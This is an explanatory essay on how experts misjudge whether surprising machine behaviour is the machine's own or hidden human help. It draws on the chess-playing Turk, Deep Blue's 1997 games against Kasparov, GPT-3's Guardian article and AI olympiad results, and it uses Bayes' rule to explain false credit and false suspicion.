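# How experts misjudge whether surprising AI behavior is the machine's own or hidden human help

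## The question and the ways of getting it wrong

In May 1997, in the second game of a match in New York, IBM's computer Deep Blue passed up a chance to win pawns against the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, and instead suppressed his counterplay. Within two weeks Kasparov told the New York Times, in *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (1997), that unless IBM could explain such play he had "to imagine human interference".

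When a machine does something unexpected, the people watching have to decide whether it acted alone or a person secretly helped. The problem is at least as old as the Turk, an eighteenth-century chess-playing automaton, and it has come up again with Go programs, humanoid robots and AI systems that write proofs. Experts have sometimes missed hidden human help and sometimes suspected it when the machine was working alone.

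Experts are judging both whether a machine or a human produced the surprising behavior and whether it was an insight or a fault. Who produced it doesn't determine how good it was, since a hidden human may play badly and a machine working alone may play brilliantly or glitch.

False credit is the belief that a machine did something unaided when humans did it or steered it. False suspicion is the belief that a human secretly helped when the machine acted unaided. A misread move is a machine's error that observers take for insight, or an insight they take for an error. One mistake can lead to another. An observer who sees a deep plan in a random slip may explain the apparent depth by suspecting that a grandmaster secretly helped.

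These errors matter beyond the single case because people draw conclusions from them about a system's capability and intent. Capability is what a system can do under stated conditions, not just what it did once. An observer who credits the system with a person's work will overrate its capability. Intent is the aim that best explains a system's behavior, and the term implies nothing about consciousness. If a person wrote an alarming message that appeared to come from a program, the aim behind the message was that person's.

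### Forms of hidden help

Hidden help is human work that contributes to a machine's apparent performance but is not disclosed to the people judging it. The most obvious form is a live operator who chooses or triggers the machine's actions as it runs. In robotics, this is usually called teleoperation, which means that a human controls the robot from a distance.

Researchers deliberately use hidden human operators in a method they call "Wizard of Oz". In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), an experiment on moral decisions, the experimenters told participants that an autonomous AI was analyzing the same dilemmas they were, but a confederate was playing recorded audio clips in a fixed order. Some clips gave only a decision, while others added a sentence or two of moral philosophy, such as an appeal to the principle of double effect. The experimenters told all the participants the truth afterwards.

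That set-up also used a script prepared beforehand. Whoever wrote the clips had supplied all the apparent reasoning before any participant sat down, so a search of the building for a person doing the AI's thinking would have found only someone pressing buttons.

Remote workers are harder to find because they do the task somewhere else, behind an interface that looks like software. They may also work at a different time. *Pseudo-Automation* (2024), a study of frontline retail work, describes human labor before, during and after supposedly automatic processes, so an investigator who watches only the live run can miss the person who corrects its output an hour later. The study's example is self-checkout, where customers do the scanning and employees supervise them. Although nobody hides these employees, a manager who reads the sales figures and counts the checkout as labor-free still credits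 the machine with work that people do.

A human can also help by selection, letting the machine make many attempts and showing only the best. In 2020 the Guardian ran an opinion piece by GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, and announced in the headline that a robot had written the entire article. According to Press Gazette's *Guardian opinion editor was blown away by AI written comment piece*, a student named Liam Porr generated eight articles with GPT-3, and an editor combined the "most thought-provoking" parts. In California Magazine, Laura Smith quotes Porr saying on a podcast that the content all came from GPT-3, "but not verbatim".

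Selecting the best of many answers can make an unreliable system look reliable to someone who sees only the chosen answer. If a system has a 10% chance of producing a good answer on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one good answer in twenty attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A log, meaning a record a system makes of its own steps as it works, does not help if it covers only the run that produced the chosen answer.

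Researchers can avoid this by reporting all their results, as Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues did after trying the AI system AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known solution in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in the rest. Reporting only the 23 improvements would have been accurate but would have left a very different impression.

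The last form is steering by prompts, where a person supplies the direction and the machine fills it in. The Guardian had asked GPT-3 for a piece on why humans need not fear AI, so the article's reassuring message was weak evidence about any aims the program had. The Next Web's *The Guardian's GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020) pointed out that an editor's note below the text disclosed this help, but readers who shared the headline without reaching the note missed it.

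### "Unaided" as a matter of degree

A machine acts unaided when it does a task without human choices along the way. People will still have trained the system, written its code or worded its instructions, and an honest description has to include whichever of these apply. Whether the machine counts as unaided also depends on where the task begins. According to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, IBM said that people had intervened with Deep Blue only between games, as the rules allowed. By that account, Deep Blue played each game unaided but had human help over the course of the match.

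The mathematician Terence Tao illustrated these gradations in a July 2025 post, which *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reproduces. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), six school students from each country get four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems with pen and paper. Tao imagined a team leader who changed the format by allowing several days per question, rewriting the questions in a friendlier form, or handing out textbooks and computer algebra software. The leader might also let the students work together, nudge them towards promising approaches, submit only the best of their six answers, or quietly withdraw the team if no answer was good enough. The students would still have written every solution, but Tao thought a team that could not count on bronze under the normal rules might reliably reach gold under some of these changes.

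Tao's list includes human choices made during the task: nudging, picking the best answer and withdrawing in silence. These are hidden help if nobody reports them. The list also includes extra time and better tools, which are not hidden help, though they change what we can infer about capability from a score. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, the mathematician Emily Riehl describes a "best-of-n" strategy, where a model generates several solutions and grades them itself. This is not hidden help either, because the system does the selecting. Riehl complains that human contestants had no such option, which is a reason to question the comparison with them but not the claim that the machine worked alone.

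That summer's actual results show how much a score leaves out. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported 35 points out of 42. OpenAI's model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet, according to another Scientific American article. Google had given its model a collection of good solutions to earlier problems and some general hints on olympiad questions. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organization could not validate the methods, including "whether there was any human involvement".

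*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* makes the fair reply to Tao that almost any high-school student would still score zero if given nearly everything on the list, short of internet searches, proof software and outright hints. Such help multiplies existing ability, so it matters most for ranking two systems, or a system against a person, and less for judging whether a system can do such mathematics at all.

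Engineers have graded machine autonomy for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for undersea teleoperation. AI agents are programs built on a language model that take actions, such as posting or running code, over many steps. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose five levels for these agents, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask permission before every step, or let a weak one run alone on simple jobs.

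Whether an agent runs unsupervised or checks in often is therefore poor evidence of its skill. The scales are also of limited help in investigating a particular event. Feng and colleagues define autonomy by how an agent is designed to operate, and knowing the design reveals little about who typed what on a given occasion. The labels can also mislead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents two scales that both use the term "consultant". On one, the consultant is an AI that acts only when a human calls on it, while on the other, the consultant is the user of an agent that plans and carries out the work.

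### Bayes' rule and the surprising move

Suppose now that an observer has seen a move that looks beyond any machine. Bayes' rule gives the right way to revise a suspicion. In words: multiply the prior chance of a hidden human by the probability of the move if a human helped, then divide by the total probability of the move, counting both the ways it could have come about. Let H stand for "a human secretly helped", M for "the machine acted unaided" and E for the move. Then

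P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | M) × P(M)]

Suppose the prior chance of a hidden human, P(H), is 1%, so P(M) is 99%. This prior should come from the base rate, which is how common hidden humans are before anyone considers the evidence in the particular case. Suppose also that the move has a probability of 0.5 if a human helped, and that the observer believes a machine would play it 1 time in 1,000. The numerator is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, and the denominator is 0.005 + 0.001 × 0.99 = 0.00599, so the observer ends up about 83% sure of a hidden human.

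But suppose the machine would play the move 3 times in 10. The denominator becomes 0.005 + 0.3 × 0.99 = 0.302, and the probability of human help drops to about 1.7%, barely above the initial 1%.

| Chance that the machine plays the move unaided | Resulting probability of a hidden human |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 83% |
| 1 in 200 | 50% |
| 1 in 20 | 9% |
| 3 in 10 | 1.7% |

The observer who arrived at 83% reasoned correctly from a wrong model of the machine. Even a little doubt about that model greatly lowers the suspicion of human help. If the observer allows a one-in-ten chance that this is a new sort of machine, one that plays the move 3 times in 10, the averaged probability of the move rises from 0.001 to about 0.031, and the suspicion falls from 83% to 14%.

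The same formula produces false credit when the numbers are swapped. If an observer thinks the machine would do this 3 times in 10, but the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the observer will estimate a 1.7% chance of hidden help when the evidence supports 83%.

Experiments suggest why people misjudge machines. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people project human difficulty onto AI, assuming that what is hard for humans is also hard for a machine. When a system fails at something easy for humans, or succeeds at something hard for them, people treat the result as highly informative about its overall performance, and their beliefs go wrong in predictable ways. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly reports that participants expected an AI's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. That is a decent rule of thumb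 for humans, but applied to a machine it can make a single strange move look impossible or a single fluent answer look like proof of general competence.

### Hume's frost

In *Of Miracles*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume considers a report that a dead man came back to life. He asks whether it would be stranger for this to have happened or for the witness to be deceiving or deceived, and says he will "always reject the greater miracle". Someone who sees a machine do something surprising makes much the same comparison, between the machine having done it unaided and a person having cheated.

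Hume describes an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. The prince was wrong, but Hume says he "reasoned justly". In a note, Hume explains that people in a hot climate have always seen water liquid but have never seen water in Muscovy in winter, so their experience does not cover the case. Frost was extraordinary to them, but it did not contradict anything they had observed under the same conditions. Similarly, experience with last year's programs supports strong expectations about those programs, but it does not cover a new machine.

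The parallel is inexact because Hume doubts whether the event took place at all, whereas everyone in the playing hall saw the move and only its cause is in dispute. Hume would also sooner believe in an elaborate fraud than in a queen's return from the grave, because "the knavery and folly of men are such common phenomena". That readiness to assume fraud is sensible when the alternative breaks a law of nature, but it leads to false suspicion when the alternative is only a better program than anyone expected.

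### Three kinds of expertise

Estimating each number in the formula takes a different kind of knowledge, and few people have all of it. An expert in the task can judge how good a move is and how likely a strong human would be to choose it. An expert in how such machines work can estimate the probability that the machine would produce it alone. An expert in deception can help set the prior by considering who stands to gain, where a person could be hiding, and what traces their help would leave.

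A champion has plenty of the first of these and may feel equally sure about the others. In 2009 the psychologists Kahneman and Klein concluded in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that the quality of an intuitive judgement depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. Chess meets both conditions well. But "No computer would play that" is an intuition about chess programs, which programmers alter with every new version. Deep Blue's project manager said in the New York Times that Kasparov had prepared for a computer, while IBM's team had programmed theirs to play like a grandmaster.

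Engineers can also miss hidden human help. An engineer who knows that a program could plausibly have given an answer has no reason to be surprised by it, and so no reason to look for a person who typed it. Catching that person takes a habit of checking how the demonstration was set up, which neither chess nor programming teaches. Hume complains that most learned people were content to laugh at impostures "without informing themselves of the particular facts". His example is Alexander, a false prophet who began among the uneducated people of Paphlagonia and went on to win over Greek philosophers and even the emperor Marcus Aurelius. The satirist Lucian exposed him.

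## What observers inferred about the chess-playing Turk

In 1769 Wolfgang von Kempelen, a Hungarian official, watched a Frenchman perform magnetic experiments for the Empress Maria Theresa and told her that he could build something more surprising. Evans (1939) reports in *Edgar Allan Poe and Baron von Kempelen's Chess-Playing Automaton* that six months later he had a figure in Turkish dress, seated behind a wooden chest, that played chess and usually won. A strong chess player sat hidden inside the chest. Kempelen exhibited the machine from 1770 and took it to Paris in 1783. After he died in 1804, his son sold it to the inventor and showman Johann Maelzel, who brought it to America in 1826. It burned in a Philadelphia museum in 1854. Amazon later named an online marketplace for human piecework after the Turk.

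Kempelen never explicitly claimed that the Turk played without human help. According to a paper by Georg Gläser and Ernst Strouhal, quoted by the Chess.com writer batgirl in *The Turk*, he opened his shows by announcing a mechanical deception. Some people still believed the machine played by itself. Karl Gottlieb von Windisch, a friend of the Kempelen family, assured readers that he had inspected the table several times and found no grounds for suspecting a hidden player. The Encyclopaedia Britannica later conceded in its article *Automaton* that it had once given the story "full credit".

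### The man in the chest

Silas Weir Mitchell, whose father was one of the machine's last owners, gives the fullest description in *The Last of a Veteran Chess Player* (1857). The chest was three and a half feet long, two feet deep and two and a half feet high. It stood on castors, so the exhibitor could roll it around to show that nothing came up through the floor. It had a small compartment full of thin brass machinery that drove nothing, a larger and emptier compartment beside it, and a drawer underneath. The drawer looked as deep as the chest, but its back slid on wheels, so the closed drawer left a space more than a foot deep behind it. The operator stretched his legs out in that space and sat on a low seat that slid on greased runners between the two compartments.

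The exhibitor opened the doors in an order that kept the operator hidden. He began with the small compartment, holding a candle behind it to show that it contained only machinery, while the operator sat in the large one. He then shut the rear door, walked back to the front and pulled out the drawer, which gave the operator time to slide behind the machinery. Then he opened the large compartment, and finally he wheeled the whole chest round with its front doors swinging loose. Evans quotes this sequence from George Allen, a professor who knew Maelzel. Mitchell's account, though it came from the owner's family, mistakenly put the operator in the other compartment at the start and had him move only after the doors were shut.

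The operator followed the game from below by watching small iron discs, one hung on a balanced lever under each of the 64 squares. The opponent's pieces contained magnets. When someone lifted one of these pieces, the disc beneath it dropped and swung for a few seconds, and when the piece came down, the disc under its new square rose and stuck. The operator repeated the move on his own pegboard, chose a reply, and made it with a pantograph, a linkage that copies a movement from one place to another. When he set its point on a square of his board, the Turk's left hand moved to the same square above, and a slight twist opened the fingers. Maelzel usually avoided full games and instead offered a choice of seventeen prepared endings in which the Turk moved first and had a winning move.

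A former operator named Mouret sold the secret to a Paris magazine in 1834. Cornhill Magazine's *The Automaton Chess-Player* (1885) concluded that none of the explanations offered before then had been correct. They were wrong about the mechanism, but several people had already worked out that a man was inside.

### Racknitz's replica

Joseph Friedrich zu Racknitz, a Dresden official, built a replica of the Turk to test his theory of how it worked. He published the result in 1789 as *Ueber den Schachspieler des Herrn von Kempelen und dessen Nachbildung* ("On Mr. von Kempelen's Chess Player and Its Replica"). He had noticed that the exhibitor always opened and closed the doors before play, and he inferred that a very small person lay flat behind the drawer during the inspection and sat up afterwards. The podcast Skeptoid reports that, by his measurements, this person had to be under five feet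 tall and less than seven inches high when lying down. In Racknitz's explanation, the operator followed the game by watching magnetized needles under the squares.

He was essentially right about the magnets but wrong about the hiding place. Because of the sliding seat, the operator didn't need to be tiny. Mitchell writes that Maelzel's best player, William Schlumberger, was over six feet tall.

Gläser and Strouhal simulated Racknitz's design on a computer and concluded that it could probably have done everything the Turk did. So Racknitz's replica was good evidence that a hidden person could produce the performance, but it couldn't show that Kempelen had used the same arrangement. Allen says that Mitchell's father, a later owner of the Turk who read no German, mistook the engravings of the replica for pictures of the original and concluded that Kempelen's operator had lain behind the drawer.

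### Willis and the winding key

Robert Willis, an English engineer, saw Maelzel's exhibition in London and published an anonymous pamphlet, *An Attempt to Analyse the Automaton Chess Player, of Mr. de Kempelen* (1821). He noticed that Maelzel displayed the machinery freely while it was at rest but shut the doors before any of it had to move. He also checked Windisch's claim that all the doors stood open at once against Kempelen's published drawing, which showed two of the rear doors closed.

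Willis's best evidence was the winding key. In real clockwork, the key turns only until the spring is tight, and the amount of winding needed depends on how much work the machine has done. The Turk once made 63 moves on a single winding, but at other times Maelzel rewound it after seven moves or three, and once after none. The key appeared to make the same number of turns each time, even when the spring should already have been tight. Willis concluded that the key turned freely and was connected to nothing, except perhaps a ratchet to make the noise.

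The argument about the winding rests on behavior that clockwork would not produce, so it doesn't depend on a theory about what machines can't do. But it shows only that the winding was a sham, and someone might still have worked the figure from outside. Willis ruled that out because Maelzel often stood too far from the chest to use a wire or a magnet. He then drew three positions in which a player of ordinary size could escape notice as the doors opened, and claimed only that this made a hidden player "probable".

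Willis got the details wrong. He thought the operator rose into the Turk's body, watched the board through its waistcoat and put his left arm inside its sleeve, but the operator never left the chest. Willis had also started with a much weaker argument than the one about the turns of the key, and it would have ruled out a chess-playing machine without any evidence from the key. He wrote that the movements of any mechanism are "necessarily limited and uniform", so none could respond to the changing circumstances of a chess game.

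### Poe's case against the "pure machine"

Edgar Allan Poe saw the Turk in Richmond, Virginia, and published "Maelzel's Chess-Player" in the Southern Literary Messenger in April 1836. The essay appears in full in Pollin's *April 1836 (Texts)* (1997). In *April 1836 (Notes)* (1997), Pollin calls Poe's argument almost entirely second-hand and traces much of it to the physicist David Brewster, who had relied on Willis.

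Poe thought he could show that a person controlled the Turk before he even looked at the cabinet. He argued that Charles Babbage's calculating engine was possible because each step in a calculation follows inevitably from the one before. In chess, no move follows necessarily from the last, and he thought the opponent's free choices would upset any fixed sequence. But a chess machine only needs a rule for choosing a move from any position, and the opponent's reply supplies the next position. In 1912 the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres Quevedo built a machine that used this principle to play the ending of king and rook against king. Evans still wrote in 1939 that no machine could possibly play chess.

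The first of Poe's seventeen numbered observations is about timing. The Turk did not move at regular intervals but fitted its moves to its opponent's. Poe pointed out that the builder could easily have made the timing regular, for example by allowing the opponent three minutes and having the Turk move at some fixed interval longer than that. Regularity is so important in machinery, he argued, that its absence meant the Turk could not be a pure machine.

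Poe was right that the Turk took irregular amounts of time to move, but a real chess machine can do the same. A program that looks ahead has more to examine in a crowded position than in one with a single legal reply, and Deep Blue's thinking time also varied. Poe treated irregular timing as almost impossible for a machine. If it is about as likely from a machine as from a person, then by Bayes' rule it should not have changed his suspicion. Timing can help identify human involvement, as it has with AI agents, but only when the investigator knows how the system behaves on its own.

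Poe's third observation was that the Turk sometimes lost. He wrote that a pure machine "would always win". He thought that once someone had found the principle by which a machine could play chess, extending it would let the machine win one game, and extending it further would let it win every game. Winning every game seemed to him no harder in principle than winning one, and he saw no reason for an inventor to stop halfway.

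Poe's argument confuses playing chess with playing it perfectly. If each position offers about 30 legal moves, looking two moves ahead, one for each side, means examining 900 sequences. Looking six ahead means 729 million, and ten ahead about 590 trillion. The principle can be extended, as Poe said, but there are soon too many sequences for any machine to examine. Even a perfect player could not force a win if best play by both sides leads to a draw. By Poe's tests, a hidden person must have controlled any chess computer that has lost a game, as Deep Blue did in the first game of its 1997 match, or taken longer over one move than another.

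The Turk's losses were also poor evidence because some may have been deliberate. Evans reports that Schlumberger was said to have had orders to lose to a Mrs. Fisher in Philadelphia, and that Maelzel once stopped a game to "adjust" the machine when it was about to beat the elderly Charles Carroll, a signer of the Declaration of Independence, who then won.

Poe's second observation is closer to an experiment. The Turk's left shoulder stirred just before its arm moved. If the opponent took back a move then, the arm stayed still, even though Maelzel had his back turned and had not yet changed the Turk's board. Poe concluded that someone other than Maelzel was watching the opponent's board. But the operator could see only the discs under the Turk's board, and Pollin attributes the argument to Poe's mistaken idea of what the hidden man could see. If the arm really did stop, a sound or signal may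 have reached the operator. Mitchell describes the remains of a numbered dial for passing messages through the back of the chest.

His fourth point is more original. The Turk rolled its eyes and shook its head only when its next move was obvious, never in difficult positions. An inventor imitating thought would have done the opposite, but a busy hidden operator would have had time for these gestures only when the chess was easy. The pattern fits a man in the chest very well, but it would also fit a modern program that ran its animations on whatever computing power the chess left over.

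Many of Poe's other observations concern the cabinet. He noted that the winding sounded wrong (7), that machinery deep in the cupboard wobbled when the chest moved (9), that the figure was larger than life (10), that the box could hold a man (11) and that cloth lined the main compartment, where it could muffle sound and serve as a movable partition (12). These were reasonable clues, and parts of the interior did move. He went wrong when he tried to say exactly what the hidden man was doing. He inferred mirrors inside the Turk's trunk (5), which no exposé of the time mentions. He thought the six candles on the chest helped the man see out through gauze and dazzled everyone else (15), while Pollin cites an explanation that they covered the smell of the candle burning inside. He also thought the Turk played left-handed so that the man could reach across his own chest and work its shoulder with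 his right hand (17). The pantograph made that unnecessary, and Kempelen may have made the Turk left-handed by oversight.

### What Maelzel let people see

The remaining observations are about the showman's behavior. Maelzel's mechanical rope-dancers moved so gracefully that Poe thought he had kept the Turk stiff and clumsy on purpose (6). Robert Gilmor, a Baltimore merchant whose diary Evans quotes, saw the same rope-dancers in 1827 and decided that a man who could make them would never stoop to hiding a person in a box. Gilmor later changed his mind. Poe also found it significant that Maelzel refused to say whether the Turk was a pure machine (8), and suspected that he seated opponents at a separate table so that they wouldn't hear breathing (13). Kempelen, however, had let people play at the Turk's own board.

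The order in which Maelzel opened the doors was better evidence. Willis had reported that it never varied. Poe said that it did vary, but only in ways that would not expose a hidden man (14). Maelzel might open the drawer first, but he never opened the main compartment until he had shut the cupboard's back door and pulled out the drawer. Poe rightly saw that this pattern was stronger evidence than a fixed routine, which might have been mere habit.

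Audiences could infer that they never saw the Turk's whole interior at once and that the unseen part could hold a person, but not where the person sat. Racknitz proposed that a tiny player lay flat behind the drawer and then sat up inside the chest, while Willis and Poe proposed that a full-sized one hid behind the machinery and then rose into the Turk's body. Both arrangements fit what the exhibitors chose to show, but both were wrong. Poe's solution was much like Willis's, even though he had objected to Willis's on the grounds that showing how something might work is "very far from showing" that it does.

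The tests Maelzel allowed could also mislead. He let spectators leave a powerful magnet on the chest during play, and Poe took this as proof that magnetism did not operate the Turk. The operator used magnetism to follow the game, though not to move the arm.

The most telling evidence came from outside the performance. Schlumberger traveled with Maelzel and had no visible job except packing and unpacking, yet nobody ever saw him while the Turk was playing. When he fell ill in Richmond, the exhibitions stopped (16). This isn't proof, since the show may also have needed him for the packing, but it pointed to a particular man, and observers could assess it without knowing what machines can do. Poe put it next to last among his reasons, and the New-York Spectator's *Notice of Maelzel's Chess-Player* (1836) mentioned it only as "a corroborating circumstance" after Poe's "ingenious reasons".

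Evans relates that on a very hot day in the last week of May 1827, two boys in Baltimore climbed onto a shed roof that looked into the room behind Maelzel's curtain. After the performance, they saw Maelzel open the shutters and lift the top of the chest, and Schlumberger, the hidden player, climb out in his shirtsleeves. The Baltimore Gazette printed the story on June 1. Maelzel denied it, and the public believed him. A Washington newspaper, the National Intelligencer, suggested that he had planted the story himself as publicity.

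## Deep Blue's moves, its logs and later reruns

Two boys in Baltimore saw the Turk's operator climb out of the chest, but nobody is known to have seen a person choose moves for Deep Blue. The argument over its 1997 match with Kasparov has therefore been about its moves, the logs it made while choosing them, and what other programs play in the same positions.

### How Deep Blue chose a move

Chess programs, or engines, choose moves by looking ahead. In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) describe the machine they built at IBM. It had 30 processors controlling 480 purpose-built chess chips, and it examined an average of 126 million positions per second in the longer searches of the 1997 match.

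From the position on the board, the program tried each legal move, each reply to it, and so on. Programmers count this depth in ply, where one ply is a single move by one side. At the end of each line the program gave the position a score, and then it worked backwards, assuming that each side would pick whatever was best for itself. If V(p, d) is the score of position p for the side to move, searched d ply deep, then

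V(p, d) = the largest value of −V(q, d − 1), over all positions q that one move can reach

and V(p, 0) is the score the program gives a position without looking any further. The minus sign is there because what is good for one player is equally bad for the other.

That last score, the evaluation, was essentially a sum over about 8,000 features of the position. Some were as simple as a particular piece on a particular square, while others required more chess knowledge. For example, a rook works best on an open file, a column of the board not blocked by pawns of its own color. Deep Blue gave a rook about half the credit for an open file if the blocking pawn could capture an enemy pawn, since the capture might clear the file later. Campbell and colleagues say this feature was critically important in game 2.

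Deep Blue searched in rounds, going one ply deeper each time. In three minutes it typically searched every line to about 12 ply, or six moves by each side. If a line contained forcing moves, such as threats that left only one good answer, the program searched it further, sometimes to an estimated 40 ply.

Each round began with a favorite move and its score from the round before. If the deeper search scored that move lower than expected, the move "failed low". The normal time limit for a move was roughly the time left divided by the number of moves still to play before the next deadline. But if the favorite's score had dropped by 15 points or more, or looked as if it might, the program kept searching past that limit, up to what the team called the panic time target, about a third of all its remaining time. Deep Blue often ran past the normal limit but reached the panic target only once in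 the match. A long pause, which Poe would have taken as a sign of a human, often meant that the score of the machine's favorite move had just dropped.

The team did keep one decision for itself during play, which was whether to accept a draw. In a 1996 interview, Horgan's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, Murray Campbell explained that the computer never accepted a draw but the team could accept one on its behalf. In that year's match, the team turned down Kasparov's offer in the fifth game, which Deep Blue then lost. The rules allowed this human choice, and everyone knew about it.

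### The stray rook move in game 1

Kasparov played White in game 1 on May 3, 1997, and by move 44 he was winning. Deep Blue then moved a rook to d1, at Kasparov's end of the board, where it did nothing to stop his two advanced pawns. Kasparov pushed one of them to one square from becoming a queen, and IBM's team resigned.

Campbell explained the move years later in a radio piece, Foo's *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*. He said the program had been calculating a move that would prolong the game, but a bug made it switch to a completely different one at the last second. He had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic behind the move. He theorized that Kasparov came to overestimate the machine and so assumed in game 2 that it could not have left him a way to draw. The statistician Nate Silver suggested in his book *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that the glitch had misled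 Kasparov about how clever the machine was.

Campbell called the rook move "random", which some programmers found hard to believe. In the forum thread *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, Robert Hyatt, who wrote the chess engine Crafty, asked who would ever program an engine to choose a random move. He thought the move might simply have been the best one Deep Blue could find. Another contributor quoted *Behind Deep Blue*, a book by the machine's designer, Feng-hsiung Hsu. According to Hsu, a bug stopped Deep Blue from moving its rook to f5. The same bug had earlier made a smaller version of the machine give away a pawn in a training game, because of how the program handled its time. Joseph Hoane, the team's programmer, fixed it the night after game 1.

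Hyatt accepted that he had been wrong about the bug. It had made Deep Blue play a move its search had not chosen. The program wasn't designed to pick moves at random, but an opponent can't tell the difference. As another contributor pointed out, Hyatt's first guess made Nate Silver's story more plausible. If an experienced chess programmer could mistake a move caused by a bug for the result of a very deep search, Kasparov's team could have too.

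Whether they did is much less certain. Hyatt still called that part "idle speculation". Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard told Foo that Kasparov thought the idea was ridiculous and that the move had no effect on his later play. Schaeffer and Plaat, two computer scientists who followed the match in New York, describe him in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (1997) as exuberant after game 1 and say the machine had played just as he expected. That was before the night of analysis Campbell had heard about, so it doesn't settle the matter. But Campbell's theory rests on hearsay and a guess about Kasparov's state of mind, and Campbell said he didn't know if it was true.

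This bug caused Deep Blue's stray 44th move in game 1, and Hoane fixed it before game 2 began. Some press accounts mistakenly use it to explain the move in game 2 that Kasparov found suspicious, but the moves he objected to in that game were good ones.

### Why leaving a pawn alone looked human

In game 2, the next day, Deep Blue played White. After 35 moves, Kasparov's pieces were cramped and his pawns on the left side of the board were weak. On move 36, Deep Blue could attack those pawns by moving its queen to b6, deep in his position (written 36.Qb6). The Independent reported that the grandmasters watching the game predicted this move.

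*Deep Blue's cheating move* (Albert Silver, 2015) reprints notes by the grandmaster John Nunn that explain the drawback. If White took the weak pawns, it would be two pawns ahead, but its queen would be far from the action. Kasparov could then advance a pawn from e5 to e4. This would open a diagonal for the bishop behind it and free a central square for his queen, giving him real chances against White's king.

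Deep Blue instead traded pawns on b5 (36.axb5 axb5) and then moved its bishop to e4 (37.Be4). The bishop occupied the square that Kasparov's pawn needed, which prevented his counterattack.

A strong human might well give up a quick gain like this to keep an opponent tied down. Engines of the time were known for grabbing material, and Nunn noted that most of them, including the popular programs Fritz and Hiarcs, readily went for the pawns. Kasparov had prepared for that kind of opponent. Greengard told Foo that Kasparov had set a trap he expected any computer to fall into, and that when Deep Blue avoided it, he no longer knew what he was facing. Kasparov wrote in Time after the match that the machine had shown "a very human sense of danger".

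Nunn was surprised too, but he asked whether the explanation was very deep analysis or some subtle programming. Both seem to have played a part. The programming gave half-credit for blocked rooks in the formation Deep Blue had from move 25, with its two rooks lined up on the a-file behind a pawn that could capture on b5. The program was getting this credit throughout the eleven moves it kept the rooks there before opening the file, a wait that a spectator would have seen as great patience.

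Kasparov's camp also noticed a change of style. In *A new era*, an account told from his side, Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich write that the machine went after material like a typical computer in game 1 but played like a top grandmaster in game 2. They found this suspicious, but also considered the innocent explanations that IBM had adjusted the program overnight or held something back in game 1. The rules allowed changes between games. According to a contributor to Hyatt's thread, Hsu's book discusses several changes that the team debated after game 1, and the value of a file that might open was part of that discussion. So Kasparov may have been right that he faced a somewhat different opponent in game 2, but a change between games would not mean that anyone was choosing the machine's moves during play.

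### What the log shows

Soon after the match, Schaeffer and Plaat reported the programmers' explanation that Deep Blue spent about 15 minutes on 37.Be4 instead of the usual three. Its first choice had been Qb6, but that move failed low when the search found that Kasparov would get a lot in return for his pawns. The bishop move kept White's gains without giving him those chances. They said all of this was within the machine's search depth.

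Hyatt's thread reproduces the log for move 37. It supports this account of the search but not the 15 minutes.

| Search round | Preferred move | Score | Seconds elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Qb6 | 53 | 9 |
| 10 | Qb6 | 55 | 33 |
| 11 | Be4, after Qb6 fell to 32 | 37 | 182 |
| 12, unfinished | Be4 | 37 | 199 |

The queen move's score fell 23 points in a single round of the search, well over the 15-point drop that justified extra time, and the bishop move replaced it. But the whole search took three minutes and 19 seconds.

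The long think was probably on another move. Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich say the machine took 15 minutes before its 35th move, when it captured a knight, and list this among their grounds for suspicion. The 36th move took almost seven minutes, according to Mader's reading of the log in *Game 2, IBM Kasparov vs. Deep Blue, move 36.axb5* (2006). These would have been easy to mix up, especially since Qb6 was possible on both move 36 and move 37. Schaeffer and Plaat were right about what happened to Qb6 in the search, but they seem to have combined it with the thinking time of an earlier move.

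Kasparov believed that 37.Qb6 would win a pawn and that any computer would therefore play it. Hyatt also concludes from the log that the move doesn't win a pawn, because Black can answer with a series of exchanges. On this reading, Deep Blue rejected the move because it calculated one ply further and found no material gain, not because it had subtle strategic reasons. At move 36 it could have won pawns, so the idea that it turned down material for strategic reasons fits that move better.

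### The draw that both players missed

Kasparov resigned after Deep Blue's 45th move. Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* lists a newsgroup post by Bill Doyle from the same day, titled "Kasparov misses a draw with Qe3!" Kasparov could apparently have drawn the game by moving his queen to e3 and setting up a perpetual check, an endless series of attacks on the white king that neither side can avoid without losing. His team waited until lunch the next day to tell him, and Schaeffer and Plaat say he thought for five minutes before agreeing that he had missed the draw.

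This made him more suspicious. After game 3, Kasparov told the audience that he knew how computers played and couldn't understand how one could find 37.Be4, a move he thought only the world's best players would see, and then miss an easy draw. Chabris reports in *Brave New Chess World* that when someone asked Kasparov about human intervention, he compared game 2 to Diego Maradona's illegal goal against England in 1986, which Maradona had credited to "the hand of God".

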